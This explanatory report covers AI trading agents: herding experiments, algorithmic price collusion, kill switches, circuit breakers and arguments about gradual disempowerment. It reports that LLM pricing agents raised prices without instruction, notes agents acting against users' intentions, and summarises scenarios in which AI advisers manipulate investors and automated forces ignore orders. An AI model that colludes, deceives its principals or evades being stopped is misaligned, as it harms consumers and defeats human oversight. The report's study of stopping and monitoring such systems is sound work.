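In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs herd, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals, replacing the people with four LLMs. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing.

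In the simplest version, the price fully reflects past trades, so traders do best by following their own signal. The LLMs did this in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. The dealer who sets the price doesn't know whether it has, so the price reacts slowly to trades. An informed trader can then profit by following earlier traders even when her own signal disagrees. The table gives the results for this version. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented them at a conference in June 2026, along with a further test.

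| Behaviour | Professionals | LLMs | LLMs with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The LLMs in the middle column avoided herding, but not because they understood the market better. In one case, the earlier trades were four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, and the price was 62. Given that history, the asset's expected value was 83 even for a trader with a bad signal, so she should have bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the history, calculated a value of 30 from the signal alone, and sold. With the extra guidance, the LLMs used the history, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm would probably give its agents that kind of guidance, so the right-hand column may better indicate how they would behave in practice.

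The LLMs were also sensitive to labels. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed their signal 98.5% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, they did so only 50.8% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news or sold on good news.

In a comment on the study in *AI and Financial Stability*, Liu questioned what would count as private information for an AI trader, since almost everything it reads is public. He also pointed out that the human results date from before 2009. The first objection is more serious. If hundreds of agents read the same false headline and sell, each is following its own information, so their selling would not count as herding in this experiment.

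### Do more capable models act more alike?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when traders share their information. They first showed seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then statistically removed the part of each trade that was a sensible response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left, which could include errors, habits and reactions to recent trends.

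The remainder was more similar between two capable models than between two weaker ones. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. By the formula above, averaging even an unlimited number of such models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

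The link with capability is based on 21 pairs from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result. The remainder is not all error, because reacting to a trend can be sensible.

In the second part, LLMs traded one asset alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and every LLM saw an estimate of it. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more LLMs in the market, so acting alike helped when their information was accurate.

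In the third part, every LLM also received eight market comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. When only LLMs traded, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. All three models did so every time when the comments were neutral.

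The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that obeyed was therefore partly following instructions. Each market contained copies of only one LLM. The experiment shows what a shared false source can do, but not whether a mixture of models would resist it better, or whether similarity between capable models would cause a crash by itself.

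### Why the results differ

| | Anand and colleagues | Hansen and Lee | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each trader knows | The same facts, or in one version a private estimate | A private signal and the past trades | An estimate of the value and the same commentary |
| What the study measures | How many redeem | How many ignore their own signal to follow others | How similar the trades are, and how far the price is from the true value |
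| What LLMs did | Split when the outcome depended on guessing what others would do | Relied on their own signal | Moved together, towards or away from the true value |

In all three experiments, the LLMs relied heavily on the text they were given. They made different trades when they received different private signals, but one persuasive commentary led them to make the same wrong trade. In the fund game, the text did not show what the other investors would do, so tiny differences in computation led to different answers to identical requests. LLM traders therefore probably act most alike when one source points clearly in one direction, and are hardest to predict when the best choice depends on what other traders do. The three studies used different models, so confirming this would require running all three designs with the same models.

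The Q-learners failed for another reason. They ran because of their own past losses, without any news or commentary. This weakness needs a separate test from an LLM's trust in false headlines, since showing agents a false headline would miss the first problem and simulating thousands of rounds of bad luck would miss the second. Anand and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that market participants use and how firms train them.

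None of these experiments can predict the size of a crash. Real markets have many assets, traders who drop out when they run short of cash, and human investors who buy when prices look too low. Hansen and Lee say they did not try to model a realistic market. Firms also adapt models with their own data and instructions, which could make their agents more different or, if they all pursue the same profitable strategy, more alike. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. An agent that seems profitable when trading 50 times a day may lose money once transaction costs are included.

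The mechanisms seen in simulated markets are more likely to carry over to real ones than the numbers are. Traders who react to the same signal, whether people or programs, can deepen a fall in prices, as happened in the Flash Crash of 2010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found the same pattern with newer LLMs. In its simulated market, a large group of agents that sold when prices fell made a crash much worse, and one fake headline could start a crash.

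Replacing one widely used agent with many separate ones does not always help. *Worse Together* (2026), by Paliskara and colleagues, simulated four settings in which people shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. In a market, however, one agent serving every seller would be a cartel.

### How pricing algorithms can stop competing

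Competition law in most countries forbids rivals to agree on prices, but algorithms can reach high prices without any agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2020 paper in which two Q-learning algorithms sold competing products. In each round, both chose a price, knowing only the previous round's prices. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

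To measure the result, the researchers used an index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both businesses would. Suppose two petrol stations would each earn €300 a day under full competition and €800 if one company owned both. If each earns €700, the index is (700 − 300)/(800 − 300), or 0.8. The algorithms in the 2020 paper typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

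To see how they stayed there, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. It gained customers in that round, but the other algorithm then cut its price too, and both earned less for several rounds before their prices gradually rose again. Unlike the Q-learners in the ECB's fund game, which counted only the immediate payoff, these algorithms also counted later profits. Each had learned that a price cut loses more in later rounds than it gains immediately. Human sellers can reason the same way, but they often struggle to coordinate without talking to each other.

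Critics of this work object that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market where costs and demand never changed. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries. LLMs weaken the objection because they have already learned a great deal about pricing in training. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues put LLM pricing agents in a similar market, and the agents soon charged well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose. The agents' written reasoning included concerns about starting a price war. A company that never considered collusion could therefore still push prices above the competitive level with an ordinary-looking instruction to focus on long-term profit.

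Winston Dou and colleagues found something similar in trading. In their simulations, Q-learning traders with private information about an asset limited their trading, because trading heavily would quickly move the price against them all. They earned more than they would have in competition, and the price revealed less about the asset's value. Sometimes the traders sustained this by punishing anyone who traded too much. In other conditions, they all learned the same excessive caution from bad experiences, without any threat of punishment. A supervisor who looked only for retaliation would miss those cases. Anand and colleagues point out that the same kind of learning made these traders richer but left investors in the fund game poorer, so coordination can hurt even those who coordinate.

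### Petrol stations and rents

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for ones that suddenly began to change prices more often and react to rivals faster.

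In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by 9% on average after a station appeared to adopt the software, but only where it had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that is a little over 2 cents. If the increase had come simply from better predictions of demand, a station with no rivals should have gained as well. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit algorithms needing time to learn.

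The study cannot show what the algorithms learned. It may misclassify some stations, and two stations might have bought software from the same supplier, with similar rules built in from the start. Drivers would pay the same extra 2 cents either way, but the legal position could be very different.

RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, is an example of a supplier shared by competitors. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued it for collecting private data from competing landlords, such as the rents in signed leases, and using the data to recommend rents to them. A landlord could thus benefit from a rival's records without contacting the rival. RealPage argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. As with an officer who follows a credit score, this freedom does not show how much the recommendations influenced the landlords.

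A settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 would require RealPage to stop using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old, and a monitor would check that it complied. The company did not admit wrongdoing and would pay no fine.

Two states have since changed their laws. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners to recommend prices, even if the data are public. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for lawsuits alleging a price-fixing agreement to get past the first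 stage in court.

Neither law clearly covers two petrol stations whose separate systems have each learned not to undercut the other, because the stations share no software and have made no agreement. Legislators could ban high prices that arise this way, but a court would then have to decide what the competitive price was. It would also have to tell the companies what to change, and an order to ignore competitors' prices would prevent a station from matching a discount.

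### What the Bank of England has found

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, has followed both problems for several years. In a speech in May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned that trading systems based on deep neural networks might learn to amplify shocks because volatility is profitable, and might collude without their managers intending it or knowing about it. He wanted firms to test such systems alongside other trading agents in a simulated market, and to set tight limits on their risk and losses.

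In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but that herding was a potential risk, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee later accused the authorities of waiting to see what would happen. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations of AI risks, including herding.

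The Financial Policy Committee set out its view more fully in April 2026, in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). It found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading. One important reason was that firms considered the systems too hard to interpret and predict. But the Committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, as the technology improved and firms changed their minds.

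The committee also said it could not leave the matter to the firms, because a firm considering a trading agent compares its own costs and profits and has little reason to count the harm to others if the agent makes the market more prone to sharp moves. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to look specifically at agents in payments and financial markets.

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in her speech *Agents of change* that AI agents were transforming markets, payments and cyber risk, and that central banks had to adapt quickly (Breeden, 2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

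By November, the committee's emphasis had shifted. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that UK financial firms were increasingly adopting AI models and agents. It refers to recent incidents in which agents, alone or in groups, acted against their users' intentions. It treats these mainly as operational and cyber risks, and its remedies are access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. The part on AI contains little about agents that trade in similar ways.

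It does discuss dependence on the same suppliers. Recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft had shown how a fault at one provider can affect many firms at once. An outage is much easier to recognise than a shared error of judgement, because the systems stop working. If a popular model misreads an inflation report, every system that uses the model will appear to be working normally.

The same record describes two crowded trades that the committee did not attribute to trading agents. After the US midterm elections in November, shares in AI-related companies fell sharply, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. In April, the committee had also noted that a small number of funds with similar strategies borrowed heavily in government bond markets. Supervisors therefore shouldn't assume that AI is behind every crowded trade. To find out whether AI has made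 traders more alike, they have to measure how alike traders were before.

### What to monitor

The easiest first step for a supervisor is to find out what firms share. It can ask each firm which model its agents use, which version, who supplies it and which news and data feeds it reads. The supervisor should also record the underlying model behind each supplier's product, because two competing products may run on the same one. It should weight firms by how much they trade, because a few firms that use the same model may place most of the orders.

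From March 2027, UK firms will have to report their important outside suppliers in a common format, which will help the authorities find suppliers that many firms rely on. Transaction reports in the UK and the EU already identify the algorithm behind a trade, but each firm assigns its own codes, so the authorities can't tell from the reports whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same model.

A list of models is not enough, however, because Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies can behave alike. They propose auditing whole populations of models in addition to the usual tests of each one. A supervisor could do this by sending the same invented scenarios to ten firms and asking what their agents would buy or sell. She should first allow for trades that the facts justify, since agents may all buy an asset because it is clearly underpriced.

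Suppose the average correlation between what remains is 0.3 in ordinary scenarios and 0.8 when a false report appears in a widely used news feed. The ten agents are then equivalent to 2.7 independent traders in the ordinary scenarios and 1.2 in the false-report scenario. An average over all the scenarios would hide that drop, so the supervisor should report the two results separately. She should also repeat the test whenever a popular model changes, and include scenarios with long runs of losses for agents that learn from their own results.

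The supervisor can check these tests against actual orders. She can measure how often firms' agents trade in the same direction within the same minute, and compare that with human traders and with the years before agents were used. She should look especially at moments when no public news explains the agreement. Orders alone cannot show why agents traded alike, because ten agents may sell together after reading the same true report. The firms' logs may show which source each agent used, provided the firms keep them and the supervisor can require them quickly.

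To detect weaker competition, an authority needs to watch margins as well as prices, because petrol prices also rise when crude oil becomes more expensive. The profit index is hard to calculate outside a simulation, because nobody observes what the stations would have earned under full competition. The authority can instead follow the German study and compare places where no station, one station or every station uses pricing software. If margins rise only where every station uses it, the authority has good reason to investigate.

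The authority can then ask for the software itself and run it in a simulated market. It can cut a rival's price and see whether the software retaliates and later leads prices back up. That pattern would suggest the software has learned to discourage competition. If the software never retaliates but still keeps prices high, the authority should vary the company's instructions, for example by removing a reference to long-term profit, and see whether the margin falls.

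## Stopping an AI system safely

Monitoring a market helps only if someone can act on the findings, sometimes within seconds. A kill switch immediately halts one system or one firm's activity, and a circuit breaker pauses a whole market when prices move too far. A bank that uses an agent to pay out small loans, for example, needs a trigger for stopping it, such as five new borrowers giving the same account number. Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agent without first finding a director. They also need a way to stop it that the agent can't interfere with, such as cancelling its login to the payment system. Loan officers must be able to take over, because borrowers will keep applying.

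There is little public evidence yet about stopping AI agents in finance. The best-documented cases involve simpler trading programs, which also acted faster than their owners could follow.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the events. Worries about European government debt had pushed the Dow down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. By then, buy orders for the E-mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

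| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The same traders trade 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
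| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, a few of them to one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what it sold. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using several methods that considered price and time. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times account reprinted in *Flash Crash report released*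 (2010). Barclays had supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* how the five-second pause worked. The exchange's software paused trading when a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. It then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The fast traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The pause probably helped by giving slower buyers time to arrive, though nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without it. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal,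 but that there were still far fewer orders than before.

In the share market, stopping made things worse. Many firms that normally offered to buy shares had programs that paused automatically after a large price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms withdrew, while others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Sell orders kept arriving and were matched with bids of one cent, which firms had entered only because they were required to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed buyers while sellers kept trading, whereas the futures exchange had stopped both sides and collected their orders.

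Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders he intended to cancel, but some economists think it very unlikely that he caused it. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen found that prices for the same shares had drifted apart between exchanges just before the crash. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* suggests such gaps might give investors three to ten minutes' warning. They would be a useful trigger for stopping a system, but evidence from one crash cannot show how often they would give a false alarm.

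### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a mistake in a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. That morning the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders after it had filled them, making four million trades in 154 stocks.

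Knight's $460 million loss came from 45 minutes of trading, an average of $10.2 million a minute. The trading left Knight with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, and Knight eventually lost about 7% of their value. At that rate, five more minutes would have added roughly $740 million of positions and $51 million of losses.

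Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions appeared, but had not connected it to its order system. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. If the limit had blocked further orders, the expected loss would have been about $140,000.

| Part of a usable stop | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 97 automatic emails before the market opened, which staff did not normally read |
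| Authority | Technology staff with no guidance on when to disconnect |
| Technical means | A screen showing positions, with no power to block orders and no display of the limits |
| Something to take over | The previous version of the software, which contained the fault |

The first email arrived at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Once trading began, the staff tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too. Rolling back to an earlier version is a standard fix for a bad update, but it is safe only if someone has tested that version recently.

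Knight's staff could have stopped the system before they understood the problem. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *r* the loss per minute if it is, *t* the minutes needed to investigate, and *C* the cost of stopping a healthy system. Stopping first is cheaper on average if

*p* × *r* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose an unnecessary stop would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business and an investigation would have taken five minutes. With losses of $10.2 million a minute, stopping before investigating would have been cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault was above about 9%. A firm can do this calculation in advance and tell its duty staff which alarms justify an immediate stop.

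### Limits before and after an order

Rule 15c3-5, which US regulators adopted in November 2010, should have contained Knight's error. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that are too large, appear to be duplicates, or would push the firm's total exposure past a preset limit. Knight's compliance staff had checked that the existing controls worked, but not what would happen if the software that sent out orders malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

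Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's unfilled orders. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. A kill function cannot reverse orders that have been filled, so if Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned hundreds of millions of dollars of unwanted shares. Pre-trade limits prevent such positions from building up, and a kill function deals with faults the limits miss.

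US markets introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. On the day of the Flash Crash, the Dow fell about 9%, which was not enough to trigger the first breaker, then set at 10%. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Individual shares have separate price bands, and trading in a share stops for five minutes if it stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds.

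China introduced a circuit breaker with much narrower steps on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

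Investors may have sold faster because they expected the market to close. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by tomorrow. Selling now costs it an extra 0.5%, but if it waits and the market closes, it expects to sell tomorrow for 4% less. It should sell now if the chance of a closure is above 12.5%. As more funds sell, the index falls and a closure becomes more likely, which gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in a theoretical paper in 1994.

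The Chinese market had other reasons to fall that week, including weak manufacturing figures and a falling currency, so the breaker did not cause the whole decline. But the gap of only two percentage points between its thresholds left investors little room to sell after the first pause. In March 2020, the US breaker paused trading on four days, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. The wider gap between the US thresholds may have helped, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

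### A kill switch for a whole market of agents?

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a topic for research, not a plan.

Project Logos is part of that research. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project puts LLM-based portfolio managers in a simulated market and compares their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS summary, the project's aims include finding out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The results should help authorities decide what to watch for,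 but they will be less useful for setting a kill switch that has to work in seconds, because portfolio managers normally make slower decisions about how to divide money among assets.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that authorities may be too slow without AI of their own. In their model, each investor decides whether to stay or run, and a crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. AI investors who try to run always get out in time, while people succeed with probability *p*. If the share of AI investors is μ, a run occurs whenever resilience is below

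(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ) × *p* + μ].

Suppose staying costs 1 and pays 2, and human investors get out in time 60% of the time. With no AI investors, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If half the investors are AI, the threshold rises to 0.40, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 becomes vulnerable even though its finances have not changed. Investors who leave quickly do more damage to those who stay, which gives everyone more reason to leave early.

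By the same formula, a rule that slowed the AI investors to human speed would return the threshold to 0.30. But the model does not include a halt that investors can see coming, and the Chinese experience suggests that investors may rush to get out before such a halt starts. In the model, precise information can also prevent some needless withdrawals from a sound system. The model illustrates how speed could make crises more likely, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

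Danielsson and Uthemann want financial authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to private firms' systems, and set up facilities that respond to a crisis automatically. For example, a central bank could start lending against government bonds as soon as their prices fell by a set amount, without waiting for a committee to meet. Unlike a halt, such lending gives investors a reason to stay, because they can get cash without selling. But firms may take more risk if they can count on the loan, and some may try to push prices down far enough to trigger it. A false report that misleads the firms' agents could also mislead the authority's AI, especially if both run on the same model.

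### Objections to stopping the agents

Halting only the AI agents could repeat what happened in the share market in 2010. If agents place 60% of the buy orders, switching them off removes those orders while human sellers carry on. Briefly pausing all trading and reopening with an auction avoids this imbalance. The exchange also needs to identify the faulty agent and keep it out when trading resumes.

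It may be hard to tell which agent is faulty. The mutual fund in 2010 was selling futures to protect shares it owned, a common practice, and its program followed the fund's instructions. An agent that sells heavily may be faulty, or it may have been the first to interpret bad news correctly. Suppose a monitor watches 5,000 trading systems and wrongly stops 0.1% of the healthy ones each day. It would stop about five healthy systems a day, and might do so for months before it found a real fault.

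Stopping an agent partway through a task can be dangerous. During the Flash Crash, some firms bought futures and sold shares to profit from the difference in price. If an agent making these trades were stopped after buying the futures but before selling the shares, its firm could lose money if the market kept falling. Firms can reduce this risk by stopping the agent gradually. They first prevent it from opening new positions, then cancel its unfilled orders, and then let the agent or a person close the remaining positions. An agent that can no longer tell which trades reduce its risk can't safely close its own positions, so someone else must be able to take them over.

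Authorities may also lack the means to stop a system. An exchange can cut off a member firm, and a regulator can order a firm it supervises to stop trading. But the same model may run agents for a London bank, a fund in Singapore and thousands of private investors who trade through different brokers. No single exchange or regulator can halt them all. The developer might be able to withdraw the model, but that would also disable the bank's customer service and fraud checks. A central switch for halting all the agents would also attract hackers, because anyone who controlled it could close the market.

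### Why stopping becomes more expensive

A bank that has just introduced a lending agent can usually go back to its old process. Suppose 50 officers used to decide 20 applications a day each, or 1,000 in all. Two years later, only ten officers remain, and they are out of practice and decide 12 a day each. If the bank stops the agent for three days, 3,000 applications arrive and the officers decide 360, leaving 2,640 borrowers waiting. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the agent over an alarm that may be false.

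Medicine provides some evidence that skills fade. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. A bank could protect its officers' skills by having them decide some applications each week without the agent.

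When many firms depend on the same few suppliers, stopping one supplier's system can disrupt many of them at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a small number of cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms.

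The UK's response is the critical third parties regime, under which financial regulators have overseen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The providers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents. They must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, according to Verdict. Regulators can demand information and make and enforce rules, but HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that this oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system.

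The list includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, although Google and Microsoft supply AI as well as cloud services. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms. In November, the Bank of England recorded the Financial Policy Committee's view that the regime would only partially address some risks from the most advanced AI.

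The regime is mainly meant to keep providers' services running. If a popular model starts giving bad answers, firms may need to stop using it while it is still available, and they remain responsible for their own contingency plans. A second provider protects a bank better against an outage than against an error of judgement, because capable models from different companies often make the same mistakes. For errors of judgement, a simple scoring model or trained staff may be a better fallback, even if they are slower.

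In her speech, Breeden raised some larger options for recovering from cyberattacks. One institution could take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, or regulators could require key firms to keep a completely separate backup system. Regulators could also require firms to be able to rebuild a compromised system from bare hardware. These options would be expensive, and she posed them as questions.

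### Rehearsing a stop

A written stop procedure may fail for reasons that only a test will show, such as an out-of-date phone number or a second login that nobody remembered. The bank can begin by having staff talk through what they would do, but it should then actually stop the agent. It could first stop the agent for a tenth of applications on a quiet afternoon, after telling only the few people needed to prevent harm.

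Suppose the bank's agent pays out 30 loans an hour, averaging €15,000 each. During the rehearsal, the organiser plants a false alarm. Staff take 25 minutes to notice it, 40 minutes to reach a manager with authority to stop the agent, and five minutes to cancel its login. In a real emergency, the agent could pay out €525,000 in those 70 minutes. If the bank lets the duty officer stop the agent, the time falls to 30 minutes and the sum to €225,000. An automatic limit on payments could reduce the sum much further.

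After the login is cancelled, the organiser of the test should check whether any payments are still waiting in another system and whether the agent has started other agents with separate access. The officers should then run the process without the agent for at least a day, so that the bank can count how many applications they decide and how many they get wrong.

Restarting a system needs testing too. In October 2011, Knight Capital spent a weekend rehearsing disaster recovery with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to its recovery list but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

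Supervisors can rehearse a stop across many firms. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Parliament that the Bank of England was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial system. In one useful scenario, ten banks would stop using the same model and switch to their backups on the same morning. A backup provider that can take on one bank's work may not have enough computers for ten.

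## Judging whether people are losing control of the economy and the state

If every bank, ministry and newspaper hands most of its work to AI, people in general could lose influence over what these institutions do, even if each institution keeps control of its own systems. A bank, for example, might still be able to stop its lending agent. This loss of influence is called gradual disempowerment, and some researchers think it could become permanent. Nobody can test a prediction about the whole of society in advance, but an overseer can examine each step of the argument separately and decide what to watch for.

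### Where the argument comes from

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was an early account of how people might lose control of the economy and the state. Christiano argued that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can use it to lower reported crime more easily than actual crime, because discouraging complaints also lowers the reported figure. As companies and governments used AI to pursue such measures, the results would drift away from what people wanted. Investors would own ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use their money to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking it had worked. Christiano thought that a catastrophe would probably not begin with one powerful system turning on its makers, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed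 that something had gone wrong.

Christiano also described a more sudden ending, in which AI systems gain influence by being useful and stop cooperating once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure. Generals might give an order that automated forces ignore. In both stories, developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Christiano wrote in the discussion below the essay that he expected developers to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

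Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they answer fastest, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. These companies sell cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they harm consumers, but they slowly use up the farmland and water that people need. Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company or correcting one model might therefore change very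 little.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state and gave it its present name. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than new results. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described an "erosion of control" through many small decisions that each save time or money, until halting the systems would cut off people's livelihoods.

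### The argument in five steps

These accounts differ in detail, but together they come to roughly this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need their work, spending, taxes and consent.
2. AI removes much of that need.
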